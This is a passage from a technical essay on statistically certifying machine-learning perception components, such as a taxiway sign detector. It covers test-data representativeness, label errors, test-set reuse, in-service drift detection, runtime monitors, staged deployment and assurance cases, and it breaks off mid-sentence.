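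They acknowledge that real datasets are often balanced across classes and do not follow the operational profile. They also note that the minimum distance between classes is hard to estimate, that inputs within a cell may not be evenly distributed, and that the independence of the estimates is hard to justify. Learning a profile for high-dimensional inputs from sparse data remains an open problem. As partial remedies, they suggest reweighting existing data, generating synthetic data, and combining records from similar earlier products with expert judgement.

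Dong and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning is as rigorous and relies on weaker assumptions. An ordinary test on inputs drawn at random from operation does rely on weaker assumptions, but it needs many more labelled examples when errors are rare.

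### Comparing test data with operational data

Engineers can compare a test set with a sample of recorded operation. For named conditions such as rain and night, a chi-squared test checks whether the share of images in each condition differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain. For a single measurement, such as the distance to the sign, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For whole images, engineers can train a classifier to distinguish test images from operational ones and check whether it does better than guessing on held-out images.

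Durand and colleagues recommend a "distribution discriminator" from an earlier project by EASA and the company Daedalean, and two indicators from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) research. One is meant to show whether the data cover a model's operating range. They report that the FAA research had so far dealt only with a single artificial neuron.

Checking one variable at a time can miss differences in how variables combine. Suppose it rains in half of all encounters and is dark in half of them, both in the test and in operation. These shares match even if the test contains no rainy nights. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, most of which will be absent from any test set.

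Compressing images makes the comparison manageable but discards details. In the underwater study, the compressed images preserved the main objects and blurred the background. If a new kind of reflection in the background confuses the detector, comparing the compressed images may not reveal it. A classifier given the full images may instead separate the two sets by a harmless difference in camera noise.

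Rare conditions are difficult for every method. A condition that occurs in one encounter in 5,000 could account for all the failures the alert's objective allows, but a sample of 1,000 operational encounters has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. If the test data also lacked the condition, comparing the two datasets would not reveal the omission.

EASA's MLEAP project tried academic methods and commercial tools for judging whether data are complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, but none of the tools could isolate the effect of any single factor. The results always needed expert interpretation, and those for speech recordings were not helpful at all.

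A better safeguard is to draw the test inputs at random from recorded operation. On average, the test set then contains conditions and their combinations in the right proportions, including those nobody has thought to name. This holds only for the places and period recorded, so it does not protect against changes after deployment.

### What operational records must contain

Records of operation can also supply evidence about failures if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad studied this "operational-data fidelity" for autonomous vehicles. By fidelity they mean whether the records distinguish false alarms from missed hazards, not whether the test inputs resemble operation. They ask whether an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can still reach a safe conclusion.

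Their example is a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned manoeuvre. Each decision has an unknown probability $P$ of being a false alarm and $Q$ of missing a hazard. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that $P + Q$ is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ and certainty that neither probability is below $10^{-15}$, and uses conservative Bayesian inference to seek 95% confidence in a higher upper limit on $P + Q$.

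Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. If the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then fails once, an assessor who knows the type needs about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know it needs only about a thousandth as many, so having less information leads to a more optimistic conclusion.

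The worst-case prior explains this. If the failure was a missed hazard, a pessimist may suppose that a good monitor's failures would almost all be false alarms, so a missed hazard strongly suggests that this monitor is bad. The pessimist cannot use this argument without knowing the type of failure. If the assessor can justify a lower limit only for the sum $P + Q$, not for $P$ and $Q$ separately, a good monitor might never miss a hazard. One missed hazard then rules out a good monitor in the worst case, and no number of later successes can restore confidence.

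These numbers come from an illustrative target, not a real vehicle, but it is still clearly useful to record the type of each failure. If the types are lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For two failures, there are three combinations to check.

### Wrong labels

To count errors, testers need the right label for every input, and the people who supply the labels also make mistakes. One wrong label in 1,000 hardly matters for Pai's limit of 10% on single images, but it matters more than the component's own errors for the alert's objective of one lost sign in 5,000.

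Suppose the labellers mark a No Entry sign where there is none in one of every 1,000 encounters. The component correctly reports no sign, but the testers count one as lost. A test of 15,000 encounters would include about 15 such false losses. A component twice as good as required would lose only one or two signs itself, but its loss rate would appear to be about five times what the objective allows.

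Experts can correct false losses by re-examining every apparent failure, here fewer than 20 encounters. This review cannot reveal signs that both the labellers and the component missed. Both are likely to miss the same signs, since faded or half-hidden ones are difficult for each. If labellers overlook a fraction $h$ of the signs that the component loses, the testers should divide their bound on the loss rate by $1-h$.

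Spot checks are too coarse to show that labels are accurate enough. At Xwing, outside contractors labelled the runway images, and the company checked a random sample from each batch. If 300 sampled labels are all correct, then at 95% confidence up to 1% of all labels could still be wrong, which is 50 times the alert's objective. A better remedy is to compare the aircraft's recorded position with the airport's survey, which lists the position of every sign. This shows which signs the aircraft passed, including any that nobody could see in the images.

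A rule of this kind also helps when labellers disagree about what an image shows. Bensalem and colleagues count such disagreement as part of the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the task. Better data collection can reduce this error, although training cannot.

Some labels depend on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. If a car's monitor brakes and no collision follows, for example, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct the alternative outcome, often by simulation. Their calculations assume that the resulting labels are correct.

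### Using the same test set again

When a component fails its test, the developers retrain it and submit a new version. The new version needs its own evidence, and repeated attempts increase the chance that a bad version passes. If developers submit ten versions, all slightly worse than the objective allows, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even with new test data and 95% confidence each time.

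If the certification team plans for at most ten submissions, it can divide the 5% risk equally among them and require 99.5% confidence for each. Each submission then requires 26,500 encounters without a lost sign instead of 15,000.

Developers can also adapt to a test set that is reused. The same 26,500 encounters are still enough if developers learn only that a version has failed. Each new version can then depend on the test data only through the number of earlier rejections, so the calculation has to cover only ten possible versions.

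More detailed feedback reduces the number of times the test set can be reused. Suppose the team also reveals in which of eight conditions each rejected version did worst. The developers could respond differently to each answer, so about 150 million versions are possible over ten submissions. A guarantee that covers all of them requires about 109,000 encounters, although this is a worst-case figure.

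Durand and colleagues propose that a certification team keep part of the data from every collection campaign and run the tests itself. The team would not release the images on which the network failed, though it could describe the failures in general terms. The developers could then not train directly on the test images, but they would still learn something about them. Alternatively, the team could give the developers the entire old test set and collect 26,500 new encounters for the next submission.

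## Whether the error rate stays constant in service

Even a test set drawn at random from recorded operation represents only the period of the recordings, but an aircraft may carry the component for decades afterwards. The test results apply to later service only if the probabilities stay constant, an assumption called stationarity. This assumption can fail even if the model has stopped learning, because the error rate depends on the model's inputs, which can change.

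Suppose that the sign detector's network misses the sign in 5% of images by day and 30% at night. If 10% of its use is at night, the average miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.075.$$

The airline then moves some flights to the evening, which raises the night share to 30%. The average becomes $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.125$, just above the braking example's break-even value of 0.124, although the network has not changed.

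If misses within an encounter are independent, the alert loses 3.9% of signs at night and almost none by day. Tripling the night share therefore triples the losses, from 0.39% to 1.16% of all encounters, while the average miss rate rises by only two thirds. Even the lower loss rate is far above the objective of 0.02%, so a test on whole encounters would have rejected this alert before the schedule changed.

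### What can change

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of known conditions | More night flights | Known error rates need new weights |
| New conditions | A new type of sign lighting | Nobody has measured the error rate |
| Sensor ageing | A scratched or hazy lens | Error rates change within every condition |
| Model update | A retrained network | The model gets different inputs wrong |

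If the mix of operating situations changes in service, the estimated error rate needs only the same reweighting as for an unrepresentative test set. *CUBICS* allows for such changes by modelling a separate failure probability for each situation.

Sensor ageing is harder to notice because it affects each aircraft differently. Suppose 99 aircraft in a fleet of 100 lose one sign in 5,000, and the last, which has a damaged lens, loses one in 100. The fleet's average loss rate rises by only about half, but the damaged aircraft loses signs at 50 times the rate its objective allows.

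### Detecting a rise from labelled results

If engineers keep labelling a random sample of images from service, they can test whether the miss rate has risen. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, updates the result after every image and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The steps below show how it distinguishes a miss rate of 0.075 from one of 0.125.

1. Start with a score of zero.
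2. For each miss, add $\ln(0.125/0.075) = 0.511$. For each detection, add $\ln(0.875/0.925) = -0.056$.
3. If the score reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, conclude that the rate is 0.125. If it falls to $-2.94$, conclude that it is 0.075. Otherwise, take another image.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the results' probability at the higher rate to their probability at the lower one. The limits of $\pm 2.94$ keep the risk of either wrong conclusion at about 5%. Six misses in a row are enough to conclude that the rate has risen, while concluding that it has not takes 53 detections in a row.

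The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average rise in score per image. At a true rate of 0.125, the score rises on average by $0.125 \times 0.511 - 0.875 \times 0.0556 = 0.0152$ per image. It ends at $+2.94$ in 95% of tests and at $-2.94$ in the rest, for an average of 2.65. The test therefore needs about $2.65/0.0152 = 174$ images on average. A fixed-length test with the same risks would need about 380.

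The images must be independent, so engineers should take only one from each encounter. If they used all 12, a single encounter with a low sun could trigger the alarm.

The same test is much slower for lost signs. To detect a doubling from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $4 \times 10^{-4}$, it adds 0.693 for each lost sign and subtracts only 0.0002 for each confirmed one. Once the rate has doubled, the score rises by an average of $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per encounter, so the test takes about 34,000 encounters. Nearly all the evidence for a rise comes from failures, and the two tests need fairly similar numbers of them, about 22 misses among the 174 images and 14 lost signs among the 34,000 encounters. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making three flights a day with two signs per flight, would take 57 days to produce that many encounters.

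Wald's test assumes that one of the two error rates has applied from the start, but in service the rate may be acceptable for years and then rise. If engineers kept updating the score, it would fall to about $-131$ over 10,000 images at the lower rate. After the rate rose, the score would take about 8,600 more images to return to zero.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

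$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the step for image $t$, calculated as in Wald's test. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5, standard approximations give one false alarm per 13,000 images and an average delay of about 275 images after the rise. If the rate of lost signs doubles, the average delay at this threshold is about 55,000 encounters. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

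### Confidence sequences

A chart detects a change but does not give the current error rate. An ordinary confidence interval estimates that rate, but its 95% coverage applies to a single calculation at a time fixed in advance. If engineers calculate a new interval at ten equally spaced points in a growing data set, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate is about 19%. If they keep recalculating indefinitely, an interval will eventually exclude it.

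A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever excludes the true rate. Engineers can therefore look at it after every image and stop whenever they like. One construction compares each possible rate $p$ with a weighted average over all rates. After $k$ failures in $n$ demands, it calculates

$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,w(q)\,dq}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}},$$

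where the weights $w(q)$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. If $p$ is the true rate, the expected value of $M_n(p)$ is 1 at every $n$. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that $M_n(p)$ has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of all the rates for which $M_n(p)$ is below 20.

The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones. After 75 misses in 1,000 images, an ordinary interval runs from about 6% to 9%, while a confidence sequence that weights all error rates equally runs from 5% to 11%. For lost signs, weights concentrated on low rates work better. If the weights follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 5,000, supporting the alert's objective takes 23,700 clean encounters, instead of the 15,000 needed with an ordinary interval. The weights look like a Bayesian prior, but the guarantee holds even if they are unrealistic,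 and unsuitable weights only make the intervals wider.

This construction still assumes a constant rate, and old data can hide a recent change. If the miss rate rises from 0.075 to 0.125 after 10,000 images, the average over all the data is only about 0.08 after another 1,000 images. Engineers therefore need the chart as well, and should start a new sequence after a confirmed change.

### Monitoring without labels

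Labels are expensive and arrive late, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the inputs and the model's behaviour. An early example, *SafeML* (2020), collects a batch of unlabelled inputs and uses measures such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to find how far their distribution has moved from that of the training data. It then estimates accuracy from that distance.

The estimates were least reliable where a warning was most needed. On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier had an average accuracy of 59%, but the estimates from the five distance measures ranged from 76% to 99%. The distance between two sets of inputs does not show whether the model handles either set correctly.

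Later monitors judge each image separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a network that finds runways during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the operational design domain. The second, an *out-of-distribution* monitor, rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network.

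The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, either missing the runway or locating it too inaccurately. The rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors detected | False alarms on correct outputs | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 11% |
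| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Rejecting 19% of images at random would catch about 19% of the errors, so the out-of-distribution monitor was hardly better than chance on these images. The monitor of internal values did about twice as well as chance. With all three monitors in use, the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Some of the false alarms are justified, because the first monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approved conditions even if the network handles them correctly. Dario and colleagues still consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

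They also degraded the images artificially, partly to imitate sensor faults. The out-of-distribution monitor then rejected far more images in most cases. The results for three kinds of damage at the medium level show a difficulty with using its rejection rate as a sign of drift.

| Images | Network errors | Images rejected by the out-of-distribution monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% |
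| Frosted blur | 39% | 19% |
| Fog | 26% | 79% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% |

Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate without changing the rejection rate. Fog quadrupled the rejection rate but raised the error rate by less than a third. A rising rejection rate is a good reason to label more images, but the error rate can also change while the rejection rate stays the same.

### Predicted uncertainty in a landing system

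A network can also estimate its own uncertainty, but on unfamiliar images it may be wrong with low estimated uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines predicted uncertainty with a geometric check adapted from satellite navigation. The network predicts where the four corners of the runway appear in the image and how uncertain each position is. The system finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It rejects the image if the predicted and calculated corner positions differ too much for the predicted uncertainty.

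The four corners give eight coordinates. Position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves only two independent quantities for the check. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the check does not detect the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when errors at different corners are more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

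They tested it by displacing the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the validation cases. The results were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and a test with one large artificial error is weak evidence of how well smaller ones would be detected. The network was also slightly overconfident, and its standard deviations would have to be about 20% larger to match the errors. With the original values, a threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of images would give them on about 4%.

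### Verifying the monitor

If a safety argument relies on a monitor, someone has to verify the monitor's error rate too. Suppose a detector loses one sign in 500 and the manufacturer relies on a monitor to catch 90% of these losses, so that only one sign in 5,000 is lost unnoticed. Showing the 90% catch rate at 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch all of 29 independent losses. Collecting that many losses takes about 14,500 encounters, nearly as many as the 15,000 needed to test the detector and monitor together.

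Engineers can create failures artificially, as in both landing studies, but the detection rate they measure then applies to artificial failures. A monitor built from training data can also become outdated when operating conditions change. Such monitors are safest as an additional protection whose benefit is not counted in the calculated failure probability.

### Staged deployment

Some failures are too rare or too dependent on real use for a manufacturer to rule out before service. Manufacturers therefore often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping and calculate how quickly the fleet may grow. They use past operation without mishaps to work out how much further the fleet can operate with a given confidence that no mishap will occur, and call this amount the *confidence horizon*.

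In the simplest case, the assessor has prior confidence $P$ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. After $T$ demands without a mishap, the worst-case confidence in another $kT$ is

$$\min_{0 \le u \le 1}\; \frac{P + (1-P)\,u^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,u},$$

where $u$ is the probability that a faulty system would have survived the first $T$ demands. The most worrying faulty system is reliable enough to have survived so far but likely to fail soon. For $k = 5$, this is a system with a 70% chance of surviving the past period and a 12% chance of surviving both periods. With $P = 0.92$, the result is 95%, so one mishap-free year supports five more years of the same total use.

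A growing fleet uses up this horizon faster. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that operate for two years, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. The horizon is then 600 vehicle-months, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon lasts only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

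Learned components need a modified version, because nobody can credibly claim that they have no faults. The assessor can instead state confidence in a very low failure probability, which has nearly the same effect while total operation is small. In one example, the assessor is 80% confident that a self-driving car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that the test fleet will have none. The horizon is then three times past operation. If one car drives for a month without an accident, three cars can drive the next month, and if they also have no accidents, nine can drive the month after.

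The first stage depends entirely on the prior confidence. If developers overestimate it, the vehicles expose the public to more risk than calculated, and the first few clean months are unlikely to reveal the mistake. Confidence over long horizons also depends heavily on it. To have 95% confidence in a hundred times as much operation as in the past, developers need almost 95% prior confidence.

In this model, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero. That may be reasonable for serious accidents early in service, but it makes the method unsuitable for counting lost signs, because even an alert that only just meets its objective has a 10% chance of losing a sign within about 530 encounters. The method also requires the error rate to stay constant, yet a growing fleet reaches new airports and seasons. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter safety, and note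 that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where the future fleet will operate.

### Continuous safety assessment

EASA extends the safety assessment into service. Issue 02 asks applicants to identify the data they must record for this purpose. They must also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to show whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that continuous safety assessment would support it in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

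The threshold and evaluation period determine what the assessment can detect. The fleet of 100 aircraft meets about 18,000 signs a month and should lose at most 3.6 of them on average. If the manufacturer investigates whenever the fleet loses eight or more in a month, a fleet exactly at the limit triggers an investigation in 3% of months, and a fleet losing signs at twice that rate triggers one in only 43%. A chart that carries evidence from month to month uses the same data better.

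Salako and Muhammad describe suitable records for a car's safety monitor. Each entry contains the monitor's decision, the software version, the operating conditions and the inputs analysts need to judge the decision later. Recording this much is practical, at least in a trial, since a large US study of connected vehicles recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts can often determine the correct label from later events, for example when a recording shows whether another road user moved as predicted.

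For the braking alert, the record should also identify the aircraft and camera, so that engineers can find a single ageing lens. It must include encounters without an alert, because a system that saves video only when the network detects a sign will have no record of the signs it misses.

### Evidence after a model update

The confidence bound for one version of a network does not apply to a retrained version. The ban on continuous learning that EASA outlined in Halldale keeps each version fixed while evidence accumulates, but frequent releases can still leave too little time to gather enough. A fleet of ten aircraft that receives a new network every three months encounters only about 5,400 signs with each version, far short of the 15,000 needed.

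Bishop and colleagues point out that the old evidence would remain usable if the developers could convincingly show that the update did not reduce safety. The assessor could then treat the old record as the new version's, and any error would be towards pessimism. This is hard to show when failures are rare. Suppose both versions process the same 15,000 recorded encounters, and the old one loses three signs while the new one finds those three but loses a different one. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur 31% of the time. Bishop and colleagues add that, with machine learning, attempted repairs may just move the failure probability up and down.

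An assessor may also be fairly confident, but not certain, that a change is harmless. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial credit. Its example is a self-driving car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

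Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence in this claim of 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The reported confidence levels seem too high. Without the winter evidence, the usual conservative formula applies and gives 82.7% confidence. With the winter evidence, a prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives only 84.7%. This prior includes a 10% probability that the car never fails in winter but is unacceptable in summer, which winter driving cannot rule out. The winter evidence therefore adds about two percentage points, not five or six.

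Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The assessor would need a reason to believe that the updated version is no worse than the old one, and for a retrained network there is no equivalent of weather statistics to provide that reason.

After an update, the recorded inputs are often more useful than the old results. The video of a sign does not depend on what the network reported, so testers can run the new version on the same encounters and calculate a new bound. The new bound is valid only if the developers did not train on those recordings and the testers allow for repeated use of the test set. Reusing recordings is harder for software that steers a vehicle, because a different decision would have changed the inputs that came after it. Recordings also become outdated as operating conditions change, so the manufacturer has to keep adding encounters drawn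 at random from current service.

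## Whether statistical evidence is enough for approval

A test of 15,000 encounters with no failures supports a limit of one lost sign in 5,000 only if the requirement, data, labels, calculation and conditions of service are all satisfactory. Specialists in different organisations usually handle these separately, but the regulator has to judge them as a single argument.

### Six premises and their owners

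An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough, in which every claim is supported by evidence or a stated assumption. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses such cases to document all aspects of a system's safety, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). For the braking alert, the main claim is that it will lose no more signs in service than its safety objective allows. The table lists the six premises this claim depends on, with examples of evidence and a possible owner for each. The owner is the person or team responsible for the premise, who must act if it stops being true.

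| | Premise | Evidence on file | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losing at most one sign in 5,000 meets the safety objective | Severity grade, fault tree, number of signs per flight | System safety engineers |
| 2 | The test encounters represent operation | Sampling plan, comparison with flight records | Certification data team |
| 3 | The labels are correct | Airport surveys, review of apparent losses | Labelling manager |
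| 4 | The calculation gives a valid bound | Pass rule fixed in advance, log of earlier submissions | Statistician |
| 5 | The bound allows for dependence between encounters | Record of how testers drew them, counts by airport and day | Test manager |
| 6 | The loss rate will not rise in service | Monitoring plan, camera maintenance records | Airline and manufacturer |

The argument fails if any premise fails, however strong the others are. Suppose the testers run 150,000 encounters without a failure, ten times as many as they need, which lowers the bound to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the regulator then grades the lost alert as major instead of minor, the objective becomes $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the test needs ten times as many encounters.

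Many of the events that undermine a premise happen outside the manufacturer. If an airline moves flights to the evening, the network and its documents stay the same, so the move does not trigger the manufacturer's change control. The assurance case should therefore list the events that require each premise to be checked again, such as a new airport, a new schedule or a different camera supplier.

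### Contracts between a component and its surroundings

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component guarantees if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. The sign detector's assumptions include a clean camera and a taxiing speed of at most 30 knots, and it guarantees to lose at most one sign in 5,000. Another contract must cover each assumption, or the assurance case has a gap. For example, the maintenance organisation might promise to keep the lens clean, and the operating manual might limit the taxiing speed.

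Even a small breach of an assumption can void the guarantee. The camera can detect a sign from 85 metres away. At 35 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up 81 of those metres. The remaining 4 metres last 0.2 seconds, which is enough for two images, but the component needs six detections to confirm the sign.

Contracts also let engineers analyse a system without analysing the network inside it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes how engineers can represent the network by a table of its measured error rates. A model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a system model, then determines whether the whole system meets its requirements. The result depends on the table, so engineers need separate evidence that the measured rates came from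 representative data.

### Carrying doubt into the conclusion

A contract treats its assumptions as either true or false, but assessors are rarely certain. Burton, Herd and colleagues have proposed combining contracts with *subjective logic*, which replaces a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: the belief that a statement is true, the disbelief in it, and the uncertainty, or the share for which the assessor has no evidence either way. An assessor with strong but evenly balanced evidence and one with no evidence might both put a statement at 50%. In subjective logic, the assessor with evidence has a belief and a disbelief of nearly 0.5 each, and the other has an uncertainty of 1.

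Suppose an assessor considers whether the test encounters represent operation and arrives at a belief of 0.90, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.08. If they do represent it, a Bayesian analysis of the test gives a belief of 0.95 that the alert meets its objective, with an uncertainty of 0.05. If they do not, the test provides no information. An assessor who gives the unresolved 0.08 no benefit of the doubt obtains

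$$\text{belief} = 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 0.145.$$

The disbelief is zero because an unrepresentative test leaves the alert unproven, which does not make it bad.

The calculation helps the manufacturer decide what evidence to collect next. If further flight records turned the whole 0.08 into belief, the result would rise to $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$. A longer test that raised 0.95 to 0.99 would bring the result only to 0.891, so the manufacturer should spend its money on the flight records.

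The belief of 0.90 is still a judgement, which the arithmetic cannot justify, just as conservative Bayesian inference cannot justify its prior confidence. Multiplying the beliefs in several premises assumes that the doubts about them are independent, but this matters little when the doubts are small. With a belief of 0.98 in each of six premises, the belief that all six hold is 0.886 if the doubts are independent, and at least 0.88 under any dependence.

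### Measured performance or a known mechanism

Durand and colleagues deliberately treat the network as a black box. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for regulators to certify each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance and the safety that comes with it. In their view, approval should depend on how the system performs over its operating domain, although explanations of a network's inner layers may help developers debug it. They compare this approach to hardware qualification. They would require the manufacturer to keep traceable records of the finished model and the certification data, and they consider similar records of the training data good practice but perhaps less critical.

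They regard an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient for approving a network, and say that EASA does too. They also expect a software process that matches the assurance level. In their landing system, conventional software checks the runway detector's output against the runway's geometry and other navigation sources.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue that performance on held-out data cannot be sufficient. They write that aviation owes its safety record to engineers who specified and understood every step of a component, and that a finite test may reveal little about inputs it does not cover. Test results alone also cannot readily distinguish a network that has learned to recognise runways from one that exploits a coincidence in the data.

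They concede that nobody can yet explain a large network completely, so they test a minimum condition. A network should represent the content of an image, such as runway edges, separately from its style, such as haze or colour, and should base its output mainly on content. Their network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They break these descriptions into 512 recurring patterns, and count a pattern as content if it behaves the same way across four image sources (two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures). The final stage of the network, which locates the runway corners, puts almost all its weight on content patterns.

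This is useful evidence, but it does not give a failure probability. The definition of content also depends on the four sources, so a peculiarity they all share would count as content even if real camera footage lacks it.

The two positions mostly support different premises. If testers draw encounters at random from operation, the bound on lost signs holds whatever the network relies on, because the test counts the losses that a bad shortcut causes. A network that recognises signs by the yellow paint that nearly always surrounds them can therefore rightly pass the test. If an airport with 1% of all encounters then repaints its taxiways and the network misses every sign there, the overall loss rate rises to at least 1%, which is 50 times the objective. Engineers who knew that the network relied on the paint would have foreseen this risk. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore supports the premise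 about stable operation, for which a test before service provides little evidence.

Engineers can find some of a network's shortcuts without looking inside it. The National Academies suggest altering the backgrounds and other irrelevant parts of test images to see whether the output changes, and mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. The research groups also overlap, as Kochenderfer is an author of both the landing paper and the method behind Durand and colleagues' failure estimate.

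### Limiting what the network can cause

Christensen and colleagues also consider statistical testing insufficient on its own, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. They add a lookup table that overrides their collision-avoidance network wherever the network is known to be wrong, so even a poor network becomes safe if the table is large enough.

The network's error rate then affects only how much memory is needed. Memory is still a constraint, since one collision-avoidance table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

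Engineers can't build such a table for camera images, but they can still restrict what a sign detector's output can do, for example by letting it alert the pilot but not apply the brakes. This may make a failure less severe and so relax the limit on errors, but the manufacturer still has to show that the component meets the relaxed limit. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods for machine learning that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

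### What process evidence can and cannot supply

In aviation's process-based tradition, developers link every function to a written requirement and every requirement to a test, and they do not assign software a failure probability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that high accuracy does not automatically satisfy certification, because engineers also have to establish a model's limits and how it behaves under abnormal conditions. A low average error rate does not establish those limits or that behavior.

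Tracing requirements to code is one of the main tools of process-based approval. Agogino and colleagues note that engineers cannot readily trace a perception requirement to training data in the same way. A requirement such as "detect the sign" has no intermediate requirements specifying what each part of the neural network should compute. Agogino and colleagues add that the usual performance metrics do not readily relate to safety objectives either. A regulator that relied on process alone would therefore have weaker evidence for a network than for conventional software, which is a good reason to ask for measurements as well.

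### What NASA and the National Academies ask for

Agogino and colleagues wrote their report to inform the FAA and the industry's standards committees. They ask for evidence about the operating conditions, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They say developers should show that their performance metrics retain the intent of the higher-level requirements, and that the model meets them after training, in its final form, and again after conversion into code for the aircraft's computer. The last check is needed because conversion can slightly change a network's outputs, for example by rounding its parameters.

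The report does not specify how much evidence a given criticality requires, but it suggests that testing on samples may be enough to validate a system statistically in some situations, such as when a failure condition has low criticality. For well-trained components, it describes random testing as insufficient and calls for tests of extreme and unusual conditions, presumably because random inputs would rarely cause an error. If the braking alert keeps its minor grade, it is therefore among the better candidates for approval on mainly statistical evidence.

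The National Academies put more emphasis on who does the verification. A separate verification team should write its own data requirements and collect its own data. Several teams could also draft the requirements independently, since agreement between them would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

The study also recommends that developers verify performance in each operating scenario, because training tends to sacrifice performance in rare cases for performance in common ones. This is much more demanding than a limit on the average. If the braking alert had to meet its objective separately in 50 scenarios, at 95% confidence in each, testers would need about 750,000 encounters without a failure instead of 15,000.

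According to the study, current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. It adds that developers cannot check some assumptions before deployment. For example, an estimate of how well a system detects unfamiliar objects holds only if the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those the system will encounter after deployment. A regulator who approves such a system has to accept that assumption and watch for signs that it is wrong.

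### A certificate based on statistical tests

The testing company TÜV Austria already certifies AI systems partly on statistical evidence. It developed its Trusted AI (TRUSTIFAI) audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, and summarised the first version in a white paper in 2021. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Its functional part rests on a principle that *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out, and requires:

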